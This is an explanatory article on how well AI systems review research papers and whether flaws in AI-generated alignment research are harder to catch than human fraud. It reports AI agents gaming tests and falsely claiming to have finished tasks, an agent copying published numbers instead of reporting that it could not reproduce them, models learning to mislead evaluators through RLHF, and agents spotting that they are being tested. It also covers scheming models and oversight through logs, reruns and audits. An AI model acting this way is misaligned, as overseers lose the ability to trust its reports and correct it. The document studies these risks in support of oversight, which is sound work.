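Google also offered the tool to authors at two computer science conferences before they submitted their papers. At ICML, a machine-learning conference, 35% of the authors who answered a survey said it had found a significant theoretical problem that took more than an hour to fix. At STOC, a theory conference, 12% said so. But only 65% of respondents at ICML and 56% at STOC considered the feedback mostly or entirely factual. The survey drew 857 responses for more than 4,700 reviewed submissions, so authors who liked the tool may be overrepresented.

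### Planted errors

Confirmed errors in real papers are scarce, so most tests use planted ones. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to rewrite passages in machine-learning papers so that a central claim no longer held, producing 713 altered papers. Five models, including the two that had inserted the errors (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), then had to list the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5 did best, but the error was among its top ten passages only 39.1% of the time and among its top three only 19.2%.

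*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) used GPT-5 to build an AI Correctness Checker. One copy of the model looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, and a second tries to remove false alarms. The team planted 90 errors in copies of five of its own papers, including simple ones such as typos in formulas, and the checker found 60.0% of them. The same model found 39.1% of the errors in *FLAWS*, so the gap probably reflects how hard the errors were and how each team scored the answers.

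Two studies from November 2026 tested newer models. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing the text or deleting key information. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. One of the twelve systems they tested was their own, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies with software that checks equations and calculations.

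| Test | Planted errors | Best system | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, machine learning | 713 | GPT-5 | 39.1% (in its top ten passages) |
| Bianchi and colleagues, machine learning | 90 | Checker based on GPT-5 | 60.0% |
| Litvak, psychology | 100 | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 | Skepthical | 70.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 | GPT-5.5 | 81.1% |

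The best AI results are well above the 29% of major errors that human reviewers found in the first BMJ paper. But the human and AI tests used different papers and errors, so they don't show how much better the models are. Litvak paid about 30 cents for a review by GPT-5.5. The 2026 studies used models from the first half of the year, and newer ones may do better.

But a journal can't assume that any AI reviewer will perform this well. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's share to 37.3%. Given the short request, Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, read the paper and replied, finding 28.8% of the errors. The detailed instructions led it to write and run scripts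 to check the numbers, and its share rose to 61.0%.

A small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews found fewer than 2% of the errors in either field, so reviews are evidently poor training data for finding errors.

### False alarms

A reviewer can find many errors just by objecting to everything. In Litvak's study, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find 71 planted errors, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were right.

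Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 of their checker's flags by hand and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. That is a good result, although the people judging the flags had built the checker. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, and the judges considered only 86 of the 263 potentially important. The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the 2,500 published papers it was run on, so an editor who rejected every flagged paper would reject almost all of them, even though most of the flags were correct.

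Weaker models can be much less discriminating. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three openly available models whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors" in their research methods, and told them to leave out anything they were unsure about. Where the models gave usable answers, DeepSeek R1 reported clear errors in 80% of articles, GPT-OSS in 89% and Gemma 3 in 99%.

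These figures only approximate false-positive rates, because some of the articles may have had serious errors. But Thelwall looked at the claims about 30 articles and found only two that seemed plausible and serious. The others were wrong or concerned small slips, such as a missing decimal point. The answer also depended more on the model than on the journal, which suggests that the models differed mainly in how readily they reported errors.

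When Zubeldia and colleagues tested AI reviewers on papers with no planted errors, fewer than 10% of most systems' flags were clearly false. Mathematical objections were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. An AI panel made most of these judgements, and the researchers compared the panel with a human on only one paper, and only for detecting planted errors.

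Models can also mistake recent papers for fabricated ones. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of AI citation checkers, found that models rejected real references far more often when the cited papers were recent. This is probably because those papers were missing from the models' training data. A checker with this fault would raise the most false alarms for authors who cite the latest research.

### Verdicts on whole papers

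Many evaluations compare an AI reviewer's score or recommendation with the human one. This is a weak test because human decisions on the same paper vary so much. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An AI reviewer that disagrees with a human decision may be no less accurate than a second human committee.

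*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that papers rewritten by a language model got significantly higher scores from AI reviewers, even though the science had not improved. Someone with a fabricated result could raise their scores the same way. A specific claim, such as that two numbers in a table disagree, is more useful to an editor than an overall score because the editor can check it.

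### What 45 experts thought of the criticisms

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) therefore assessed individual criticisms. They took 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals, along with the original human reviews, and had three AI models review the manuscripts as first submitted. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms in their own fields, judging whether each was correct, how significant it was on a scale from 0 to 2, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

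The experts also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper, which gives two points of comparison:

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Average significance of correct criticisms | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |
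| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more significant on average. This may be partly because the AI reviewers were told to give at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers had no limit and often included minor points. Judging significance is also subjective, and two experts rating the same criticism chose the same level only 60% of the time.

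A common fault was claiming that a paper lacked something it contained. Claude, for example, said that an air pollution study had not corrected for a known bias in its climate models, although the paper described the correction in detail. The AI reviewers also tended to demand things that a field does not normally expect. But when source code was available, they opened it and found mismatches with the text. One expert said they rarely did this themselves because it took too long.

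The study shows how good the criticisms were, but not what share of each paper's errors the reviewers found, because nobody had a complete list of those errors.

### How much a second AI reviewer adds

Kim and colleagues also paired every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another reviewer of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper in 21.0% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3.1% of pairs from two humans.

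The sevenfold difference partly reflects the length of the reviews. The AI reviews averaged about four criticisms and the human ones about nine. If two reviewers agree on two points, 12.5% of the 16 possible pairs of criticisms match when each reviewer made four, but only 2.5% of the 81 possible pairs match when each made nine. Length alone would explain only a fourfold or fivefold gap.

As with human reviewers, overlap reduces what a panel can find. Let p₁ and p₂ be the sensitivities of two reviewers, and let p₁₂ be the share of errors that both find. Together they find

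p₁ + p₂ − p₁₂.

Suppose two AI reviewers each find 60% of the errors. If their misses are statistically independent, they both find the same 36% of the errors, and together they find 84%. If they tend to notice the same errors and both find the same 50%, together they find only 70%.

The study has no list of true errors, but the human reviewers' criticisms can serve as a rough substitute. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points that humans made. Three independent reviewers at that rate would raise 61% between them, but the three AI reviewers together raised 46.3%. Some of this shortfall would occur with human panels too, because some points are easier to notice than others.

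AI reviewers also tend to miss the same planted errors. In Litvak's main comparison, seven of the 100 errors escaped all eleven systems. If the systems had missed errors independently, each error would have had about a 1 in 6,500 chance of escaping them all. Combining the systems still helped a lot, since the best single one missed 29. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so a journal that can afford several AI reviews should use different models.

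A human reviewer may raise criticisms that another AI model would not. Kim and colleagues found that replacing one human on a panel with an AI reviewer barely reduced the variety of criticisms, but an all-AI panel missed more than half of the points humans had raised.

### Reviewers who can rerun the analysis

An AI system may also help by rerunning a study's analysis. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, tested this in a randomised experiment with 288 researchers in 103 teams. Each team received a published social-science paper with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results and look for coding errors.

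Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams could not read the paper, data or code themselves and had to work through ChatGPT. The experiment ran from February to November 2024, first with GPT-4 and later with GPT-4o.

| Teams | Reproduced the results | Major coding errors found per team |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only (33) | 94% | 1.36 |
| AI-assisted (35) | 91% | 0.63 |
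| AI-led (35) | 37% | 0.23 |

AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as well as human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors, possibly because they trusted ChatGPT instead of reading the code closely. AI-assisted teams that used ChatGPT less found more errors, but this is weak evidence for that explanation because the researchers did not assign how much each team used it. The difference in errors found also appeared only among teams working in Stata, one of the two programming languages in the experiment.

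The result for AI-led teams is out of date. The later journal version, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), calls it a likely lower bound on what AI can do. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave newer agents the data and code for 54 papers. Without human help, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, reproduced every selected result for 78.0% of the papers, and OpenAI's Codex did so for 35.8%. The papers differ from those in the earlier experiment, but in both studies the researchers had first confirmed that the results were reproducible.

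Reproducing a result is easier than finding what is wrong with it, because code with a serious mistake can still produce the published number. A stricter check is to have an agent write its own code from the paper's description and the data. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) found that agents could recover many social-science results this way. When they couldn't, it was often because the method was described unclearly, so a mismatch would not be strong evidence of error.

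Alizadeh and colleagues also found that seeing the paper can make an agent a worse checker. Their test included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Without the paper, Claude Code correctly reported this every time. When it had the paper, its accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3%, and it tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that it could not reproduce it. An agent that does this could miss fabrication, since missing data may be the only sign that no experiment took place. A journal could reduce the risk by having the agent submit its results before it sees the paper.

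### What an AI reviewer can tell about fabrication

None of these tests measures how often AI reviewers catch invented data. As in the trials with human reviewers, the planted errors usually left something wrong in the text. Son and colleagues excluded from SPOT errors that a reader could detect only with other papers, outside data or code. That was fair to the models, but it left out much of the evidence that exposes fabrication. *LLM-REVal* (2025) notes that fabricated findings are inherently difficult to identify during review unless the paper contains explicit contradictions or factual errors.

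More capable models should catch more of the careless fabricators, since a model can compare every table with the text for a few cents. But if a fabricated paper is indistinguishable from an honest report of the same experiment, a reviewer who sees only the paper is equally likely to flag either version. The reviewer's sensitivity on such papers therefore equals its false-positive rate. If 1% of them are fabricated, then 1% of the flagged ones are too, so a flag gives the editor no information. A more capable reviewer would do no better, because it still could not compare the paper with results it never received.

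Real fabricators don't usually reach this standard, but AI reviewers could help them get closer. An honest author can run a tool like Google's before submission to improve a paper, but a fabricator can use it to find and fix inconsistencies that might have exposed the fraud.

The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's study, all omissions, are a milder version of the same problem. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and none of the systems' reviews mentioned that some might have been left out. A careful reviewer could have asked about this, but could only have learned the answer from the authors or their records.

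Access to outside evidence helps AI reviewers find errors. Skepthical downloads the papers a manuscript cites, and it found 46.7% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could also have downloaded the papers but never did, so a journal would need to require this step. To check a measurement, an AI reviewer would also need the raw data, which a journal would have to get from the author.

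## Are flaws in AI research harder to catch than human fraud?

A reviewer who sees only a finished paper has the same evidence whether a person invented the result or an AI agent got it wrong. The two cases differ in how the flaw arose and in what else a checker can do. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that errors will be harder to find in AI-generated research than in human research. The counterargument is that a checker can log, rerun and question an AI agent in ways that are impossible with a human researcher. Whether the AI's flaws are harder to catch overall seems to depend mostly on the field and on who holds the records.

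### Errors that survive training for approval

Bowkis and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. They write about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. They consider a plan in which AI agents study whether the next, more capable model is safe. This research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely that model is to be scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be badly wrong without anyone noticing, even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

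One reason flaws in AI research can be harder to catch than human fraud is that developers train models partly on human approval. This training discourages the errors people spot but leaves alone or even rewards the ones they miss.

Suppose an agent makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch half of the errors overall. If training removes 40 of the obvious errors, reviewers catch only 14 of the remaining 60 (23%). The research has still improved slightly, because the number of missed errors falls from 50 to 46. But if training turns those 40 obvious errors into subtle ones, reviewers miss 82 out of 100.

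There is direct evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training models on human approval. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming tasks. On question answering, it rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with one training reward and from 40.8% to 48.2% with another. Evaluators approved more answers after training, though the answers were not necessarily more correct. The effect was much smaller when the researchers trained the model with a better reward, so more accurate checking during training should help. The study used older models and set questions, so the effect on whole research papers could be larger or smaller.

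Human fraudsters also select for what reviewers miss, and do it on purpose. Someone who forges ten blots and publishes the most convincing one may well be harder to catch than an agent trained on approval. But most researchers never fabricate anything, while training affects everything a model writes.

### Strange mistakes and arguments nobody can follow

AI agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the name, it may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not look for it. Models can also identify a text's author from subtle clues, and such clues could reveal a test in ways that no reviewer would think to check.

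These examples are illustrations, and nobody seems to have measured whether reviewers miss such mistakes more often than those made by people. A trial could test this by planting errors of similar severity from people and from agents. Reviewers' disadvantage may be temporary, because once someone has noticed a revealing file name, a program can search every other project for it.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry that future alignment research may rest on concepts that people cannot understand. There is no direct evidence for this yet. The closest current examples are AI-generated proofs too long for anyone to read comfortably. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of code, and the written material for an OpenAI result in mathematical physics filled 1,147 pages (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve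 secrète*). A computer can check a formal proof of any length, but no comparable program can check an argument that an AI system is safe. Fraudsters rarely pose this problem because they usually want their papers to look ordinary.

### More papers than referees

AI agents can produce research much faster than people can review it. OpenAI's mathematics release in October 2026 contained 722 manuscripts. That same month, the First Proof Project recruited about 30 expert referees to grade five AI systems' answers to ten unpublished mathematics problems, which is at most 50 solutions (*Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). At the same ratio, OpenAI's release would have needed more than 430 referees.

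The volume is well documented, but its effect on how many errors reviewers catch is less certain. Bowkis and colleagues plausibly expect reviewers under time pressure to miss more, but nobody has measured this for AI research. Volume also makes it harder to see how papers depend on one another. Ten papers form 45 pairs, while 722 form 260,281. Even checking every pair might not be enough, because a group of papers can share a weakness that comparing any two of them would not reveal.

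OpenAI withdrew three of these manuscripts over a shared sign error. Two of the papers depended on the third, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), so the connection was easy to trace. It would be harder to trace if a model made the same mistake independently in several papers.

### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

There is good evidence that language models share errors, even when different companies made them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on one benchmark. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. Having the same developer raised agreement by only about two percentage points.

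This makes a panel of AI reviewers less useful than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how short sentences relate to one another, for example whether one contradicts the other. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then k judges are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

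The same calculation for human annotators gave between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which supports the claim that AI errors are more correlated than human ones. But Kohli defined the correct answer as the one most human annotators chose. If most people made the same mistake, the study counted it as correct, so human errors looked more independent than they were.

Using models from different families helps less than one might hope. Suppose that two checkers wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and that their errors have correlation ρ. They both accept the same false claim with probability

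p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two AI checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, that rises to 9.8%, and cutting the correlation to 0.26 lowers it only to 8.2%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found correlations of this size when they read 15 models' verdicts on simple claims from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate checker may therefore be a better choice than one from a different company.

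### Ten papers that share one assumption

Correlated errors matter most when someone combines many results into one conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next AI model isn't scheming. If all ten assume the same mistaken theory of how AI agents behave, they may all be wrong.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much this matters. Before reading the papers, a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is scheming. Each paper reports one test, which a model that isn't scheming always passes. A scheming model passes half the time if the paper's assumption is true and always passes if it is false. Let a be the probability that an assumption is false, here 10%. If n papers have n separate assumptions, a scheming model passes every test with probability

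((1 + a) / 2)ⁿ.

If they all share one assumption, the probability is

a + (1 − a) / 2ⁿ.

The table shows the remaining probability that the model is scheming after it has passed every test.

| Number of papers | Separate assumptions | One shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 2.4% |

With ten papers, the risk is about 40 times as high if they share an assumption as if they don't. Another 90 papers barely reduce the risk because none of them tests the assumption, so a single experiment testing it would be more useful.

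Readers might protect themselves by trusting AI papers less, and much of the harm would then be wasted research rather than false confidence. But the calculation already includes a 10% chance that each paper rests on a false assumption. The company is overconfident because it treats those chances as independent. The company could instead ask an agent to pick out a few key papers, but then it would have to trust the agent's choice.

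Human researchers in the same field can make the same mistakes because they share methods and beliefs. Peer review does little to catch these shared mistakes because reviewers usually judge one paper at a time. AI agents probably make the problem worse because they also share training data and, when they are copies of one model, weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

### What a checker can do with an AI agent

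A journal investigating fraud depends heavily on the suspect for files, which the suspect may have lost or refuse to share. By contrast, an AI agent's operator can log its work automatically. In the comparison described earlier, access to logs and code raised an AI auditor's sensitivity from 47% to 78%.

A checker can also repeat the work with changed inputs. Suppose an agent reports that a drug helped patients. The checker could shuffle the labels showing who received the drug and give the data to a fresh copy of the agent with no record of the change. The benefit should usually disappear. If fresh copies keep reporting a benefit, the agent may be inventing results or searching until it finds something positive. Few human researchers would agree to repeat an analysis 50 times, and those who did would remember their earlier attempts.

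An agent is also easier to question than a scientist. An editor who asks a scientist for raw data may seem to be making an accusation, and publishers worry about being sued. An agent has no career or legal rights to protect, so a checker can routinely question every result. But the company that owns the agent may still have a reputation to defend, and the agent's explanation may be as wrong as its paper. The agent's answers are most useful when they point to something the checker can confirm independently.

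A fault in one paper is also stronger evidence of faults in the rest when the same model wrote them all. One duplicated figure is a good reason to check an author's other papers, and the same applies to everything a model has produced. Correlated errors can therefore be easier to catch, because a checker has a thousand chances to notice a mistake that recurs in a thousand papers. The benefit shrinks if the checker is an AI system with the same blind spot.

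But these advantages mainly belong to whoever controls the model. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came from an unreleased internal model, so outsiders cannot rerun or question it. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer note in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI released the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. The First Proof Project published the AI systems' logs along with their solutions and the referees' reports, so much fuller disclosure is possible, at least on a small scale.

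A complete log can still be hard to interpret. Ding and colleagues cite research in which even leading models were right only about 14% of the time when asked to identify the step where a group of AI agents had gone wrong. Locating a failure, which the test measured, is harder than noticing one, but the result suggests that keeping logs is not enough.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

The argument that flaws in AI research are easier to catch than human fraud is strongest in formal mathematics. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, an author writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a program checks that every step follows. Persuasive writing has no effect on the result, and the program can check thousands of proofs without becoming less accurate.

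In 2026, OpenAI proved in Lean that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. A committee of five outside experts reviewed the proof. In early November, the committee was checking that the proof's definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, according to a statement by Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*.

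Douglas and colleagues later explained that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, but the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." OpenAI's first formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work, a fault that Lean does not check for.

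A simpler example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which can be misstated in two ways. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version that allows zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Lean would reject any attempted proof. Stating the theorem only for n = 4, a case that Fermat proved, is a more dangerous mistake, because Lean would accept a correct proof and only a person who read the statement would notice that most of the theorem was missing.

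Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code always covered the main result, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. The Xena blog describes an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem. Its formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which is still far less to read than the full proof. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the most complicated definitions.

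### How the answer changes by field

Ding and colleagues rank fields by the strongest independent check available in each. Fields that can use formal proof are at the top, followed by those that can test running code and then those that can use physical experiments or simulations. Fields that rely on human judgement rank much lower, and those that rely on a model's judgement of its own work are at the bottom. Most of the AI research agents they surveyed work in the lower-ranked fields.

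| Type of research | Strongest available check | What a person must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Run the proof through a proof checker | Whether the formal statement says what the paper claims |
| Computational work | Rerun the code, including with changed inputs | Whether the data are genuine and the design suits the question |
| Laboratory experiments | Repeat the experiment | Whether the samples and measurements were what the paper says |
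| Judgements about evidence | Ask several independent experts | Whether the experts share a mistake |

Failed attempts also matter more in some fields than in others. OpenAI's model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave it, according to Leech and colleagues. The failures don't make a correct proof any weaker. But if an agent ran 4,000 experiments on treatments that did nothing, using a test with a 5% false-positive rate, about 200 experiments would appear to show an effect. A reader would need to know about all 4,000 to judge any one of those results.

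Logs are much less useful for checking laboratory work. A robot's log can show that it took five millilitres from a bottle labelled "insulin", but not that the bottle contained insulin. Rerunning the agent's code repeats the analysis but not the chemistry. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, an automated laboratory reported to have made dozens of inorganic compounds. Later scrutiny raised questions about how it had identified them. To settle such questions, someone has to re-examine the samples or make the compounds again, as with human research.

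Flaws in AI research are most likely to be harder to catch than human fraud when they lie in judgements about what evidence means. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether another is scheming. A checker can rerun the experiment but must still decide how relevant it is, and experts may disagree. Such flaws are more like the mistaken theories that whole fields once accepted than like fraud, because a researcher who honestly misreads good evidence has not committed fraud.

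### Does it matter whether anyone meant to deceive?

A human fraudster knows that the experiment did not happen, but an AI agent may report placeholder data as a finding without intending to deceive. Claude's analysis of the empty sensor file could be an example.

Developers' own tests suggest that agents often misreport work they cannot complete. Bowkis and colleagues cite reports in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. These figures do not show that either model had a longer-term plan. They come from unusually hard conditions, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

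Whether a flaw was deliberate matters little to a checker who has only the paper, but much more to one who has the work records. An agent with no plan to deceive will often leave the placeholder code in the records, and one of the systems described earlier logged its reason for replacing the real dataset. A deliberate deceiver would try to remove such traces or forge new ones. Rerunning a project is also a less reliable check if the agent can tell when someone is testing it.

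Fear of losing a job may deter a scientist from inventing data, but it cannot stop an AI agent from making a mistake it doesn't recognise. Developers can train the agent to avoid errors that checkers find, but this may also teach it to produce errors the checkers miss. Ding and colleagues describe the same risk in training a system to write papers that a particular AI reviewer will score highly.

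How hard a flaw is to catch may depend largely on whether it adapts to the checks. Human fraud adapts because the fraudster wants to get past them. An agent's honest errors usually won't adapt during a single project, so they are easier to catch with a good audit. But if agents are trained on the audit's results over many rounds, their errors could become as well hidden as deliberate fraud.

### Can science correct the errors later?

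Reviewers miss many errors, but science has still made progress because later work often exposes them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. On this view, a hidden flaw in an AI paper is a temporary problem, and faster research might expose it sooner.

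Bowkis and colleagues accept that this works in much of science, especially where ideas are easy to test. But they argue that a company may act on a safety assessment before anyone corrects it. If a powerful AI model is wrongly judged safe, the company may release it, and the first clear evidence of the mistake could be serious harm. Researchers can't safely test the claim by letting a possibly dangerous model act freely to see what happens.

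The timing supports their concern. A typical retraction comes about two years after publication, while Anthropic published its safety reports for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 two months apart. An error in one assessment could therefore affect several generations of models, particularly if each generation helps assess the next. OpenAI withdrew its three flawed manuscripts within a day, but a sign error in a proof is much easier to confirm than a mistaken judgement about a model's hidden goals.

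Human research can also do harm before anyone corrects it, as when doctors rely on a fabricated drug trial. And many mistakes about AI systems are reversible, since a company can withdraw a model that behaves badly in ordinary use. Bowkis and colleagues' argument is strongest for a future model that could cause severe harm before people noticed or could stop it. For most other AI research, later correction is still a safeguard, though it is slow and misses many flaws.

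## What kind of oversight do these findings support?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith calls an evaluation of research output-focused if it examines the work itself and process-focused if it examines how the work was produced. For example, someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics, or can find out who wrote it and whether other experts reviewed it.

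Most checking mixes the two. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect seems unable to make up such a story. If the suspect could easily invent one, the same details would prove little. Image generators have similarly weakened western blots as evidence by making them easier to fake.

Peer review mostly evaluates outputs and relies on trust in authors for what reviewers can't see. Carlsmith points out that an employer who can catch a programmer's innocent bugs, but not deliberately hidden ones, is still safe if the employer has good reason to think the programmer isn't hiding any. Such reasons may be harder to find for an AI agent. Since reviewers miss so much in finished papers, oversight of AI research should put more effort into checking the process and measuring how well the checkers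 work.

### Work records and independent reruns

An organisation that relies on AI-generated research can require every result to come with its input data, code, random seeds and a log of all attempts, including failed ones. In the test described earlier, an AI auditor was much better at detecting faults when it had access to logs and code. The log should come from the system that runs the agent, not from the agent.

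Sharing records is practical for computational work, even at high volume. An AI research system called FARS wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, starting in February 2026. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) reports that FARS's code and intermediate files are public.

With the records, someone other than the agent can rerun the work. This may take much less computing than the original project. If an agent tried 200 versions of an experiment and reported one, rerunning that one takes about 1/200 as much. But if the reported result was just the luckiest of the 200, it will still reproduce perfectly on the same data, so the checker should also try the method on data the agent never had, where a lucky result will usually shrink.

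Neither step shows that the input data are real, so a checker still has to trace them to a source outside the agent's control. Privacy rules and trade secrets may prevent an organisation from publishing this evidence, but the organisation can still let an outside auditor inspect it.

### Random audits

Tracing every result to its source would take too long, so an organisation could trace only a random sample. Suppose it audits 5% of outputs and an audit detects 80% of flaws. The chance of catching any given flawed output is then 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%.

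The chance of catching an unreliable system is much higher, because the system produces many flawed outputs. Let q be the share of outputs audited, s the sensitivity of an audit, and b the share of outputs that are flawed. The probability of catching at least one flawed output among N is

1 − (1 − qsb)ᴺ.

With q = 5% and s = 80%, this gives:

| Share of outputs that are flawed | 100 outputs | 1,000 outputs | 5,000 outputs |
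|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% | 8% | 33% |
| 2% | 8% | 55% | 98% |
| 10% | 33% | 98% | almost 100% |

Each flaw that the audits find also represents about 25 in the full set, since they catch only one in 25.

If each audit took eight hours, roughly the time the American Journal of Political Science needed to rerun an analysis, auditing 5% of 5,000 outputs would take 2,000 hours, or about one person's working year. If all 250 audits found no flaws, the organisation could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1.5% of outputs were flawed. This estimate also assumes that auditors could recognise any flaw the system makes. More audits won't reveal a kind of error that auditors always overlook.

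Random audits give little protection against a single grave error, because they miss it 96% of the time. An organisation should fully check any claim that would lead to an action that is hard to reverse, such as giving patients a new drug or releasing a powerful AI model. Even a full check with 80% sensitivity misses one flaw in five, so these claims need more than one kind of check.

Auditors can also pick work that looks risky. The *AIMC* tool helps by mapping a large body of AI-written papers by topic, novelty, review score and recurring weaknesses. But its scores come from an AI reviewer, so a convincing fabrication could score well and auditors could miss it. Auditors should choose at least part of the sample at random, to catch such cases and to estimate the flaw rate fairly.

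*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes auditing the people responsible for AI-generated work as well. Auditors would choose a project and question its team for up to about 90 minutes, much like examiners at a thesis defence. The team could use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. If nobody could explain an important part of the project, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it.

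There seems to be a real need to audit whether teams understand their own work. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They calculate that if a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only 80% of failures, the numbers rise to 21 and 113. The proposal is untested, and a team could understand an analysis perfectly without knowing that its data were invented.

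### Planted errors as a routine test

The audit calculation requires an estimate of sensitivity, which most organisations don't have. They can get one by planting errors, which can also help them estimate how many real errors are left.

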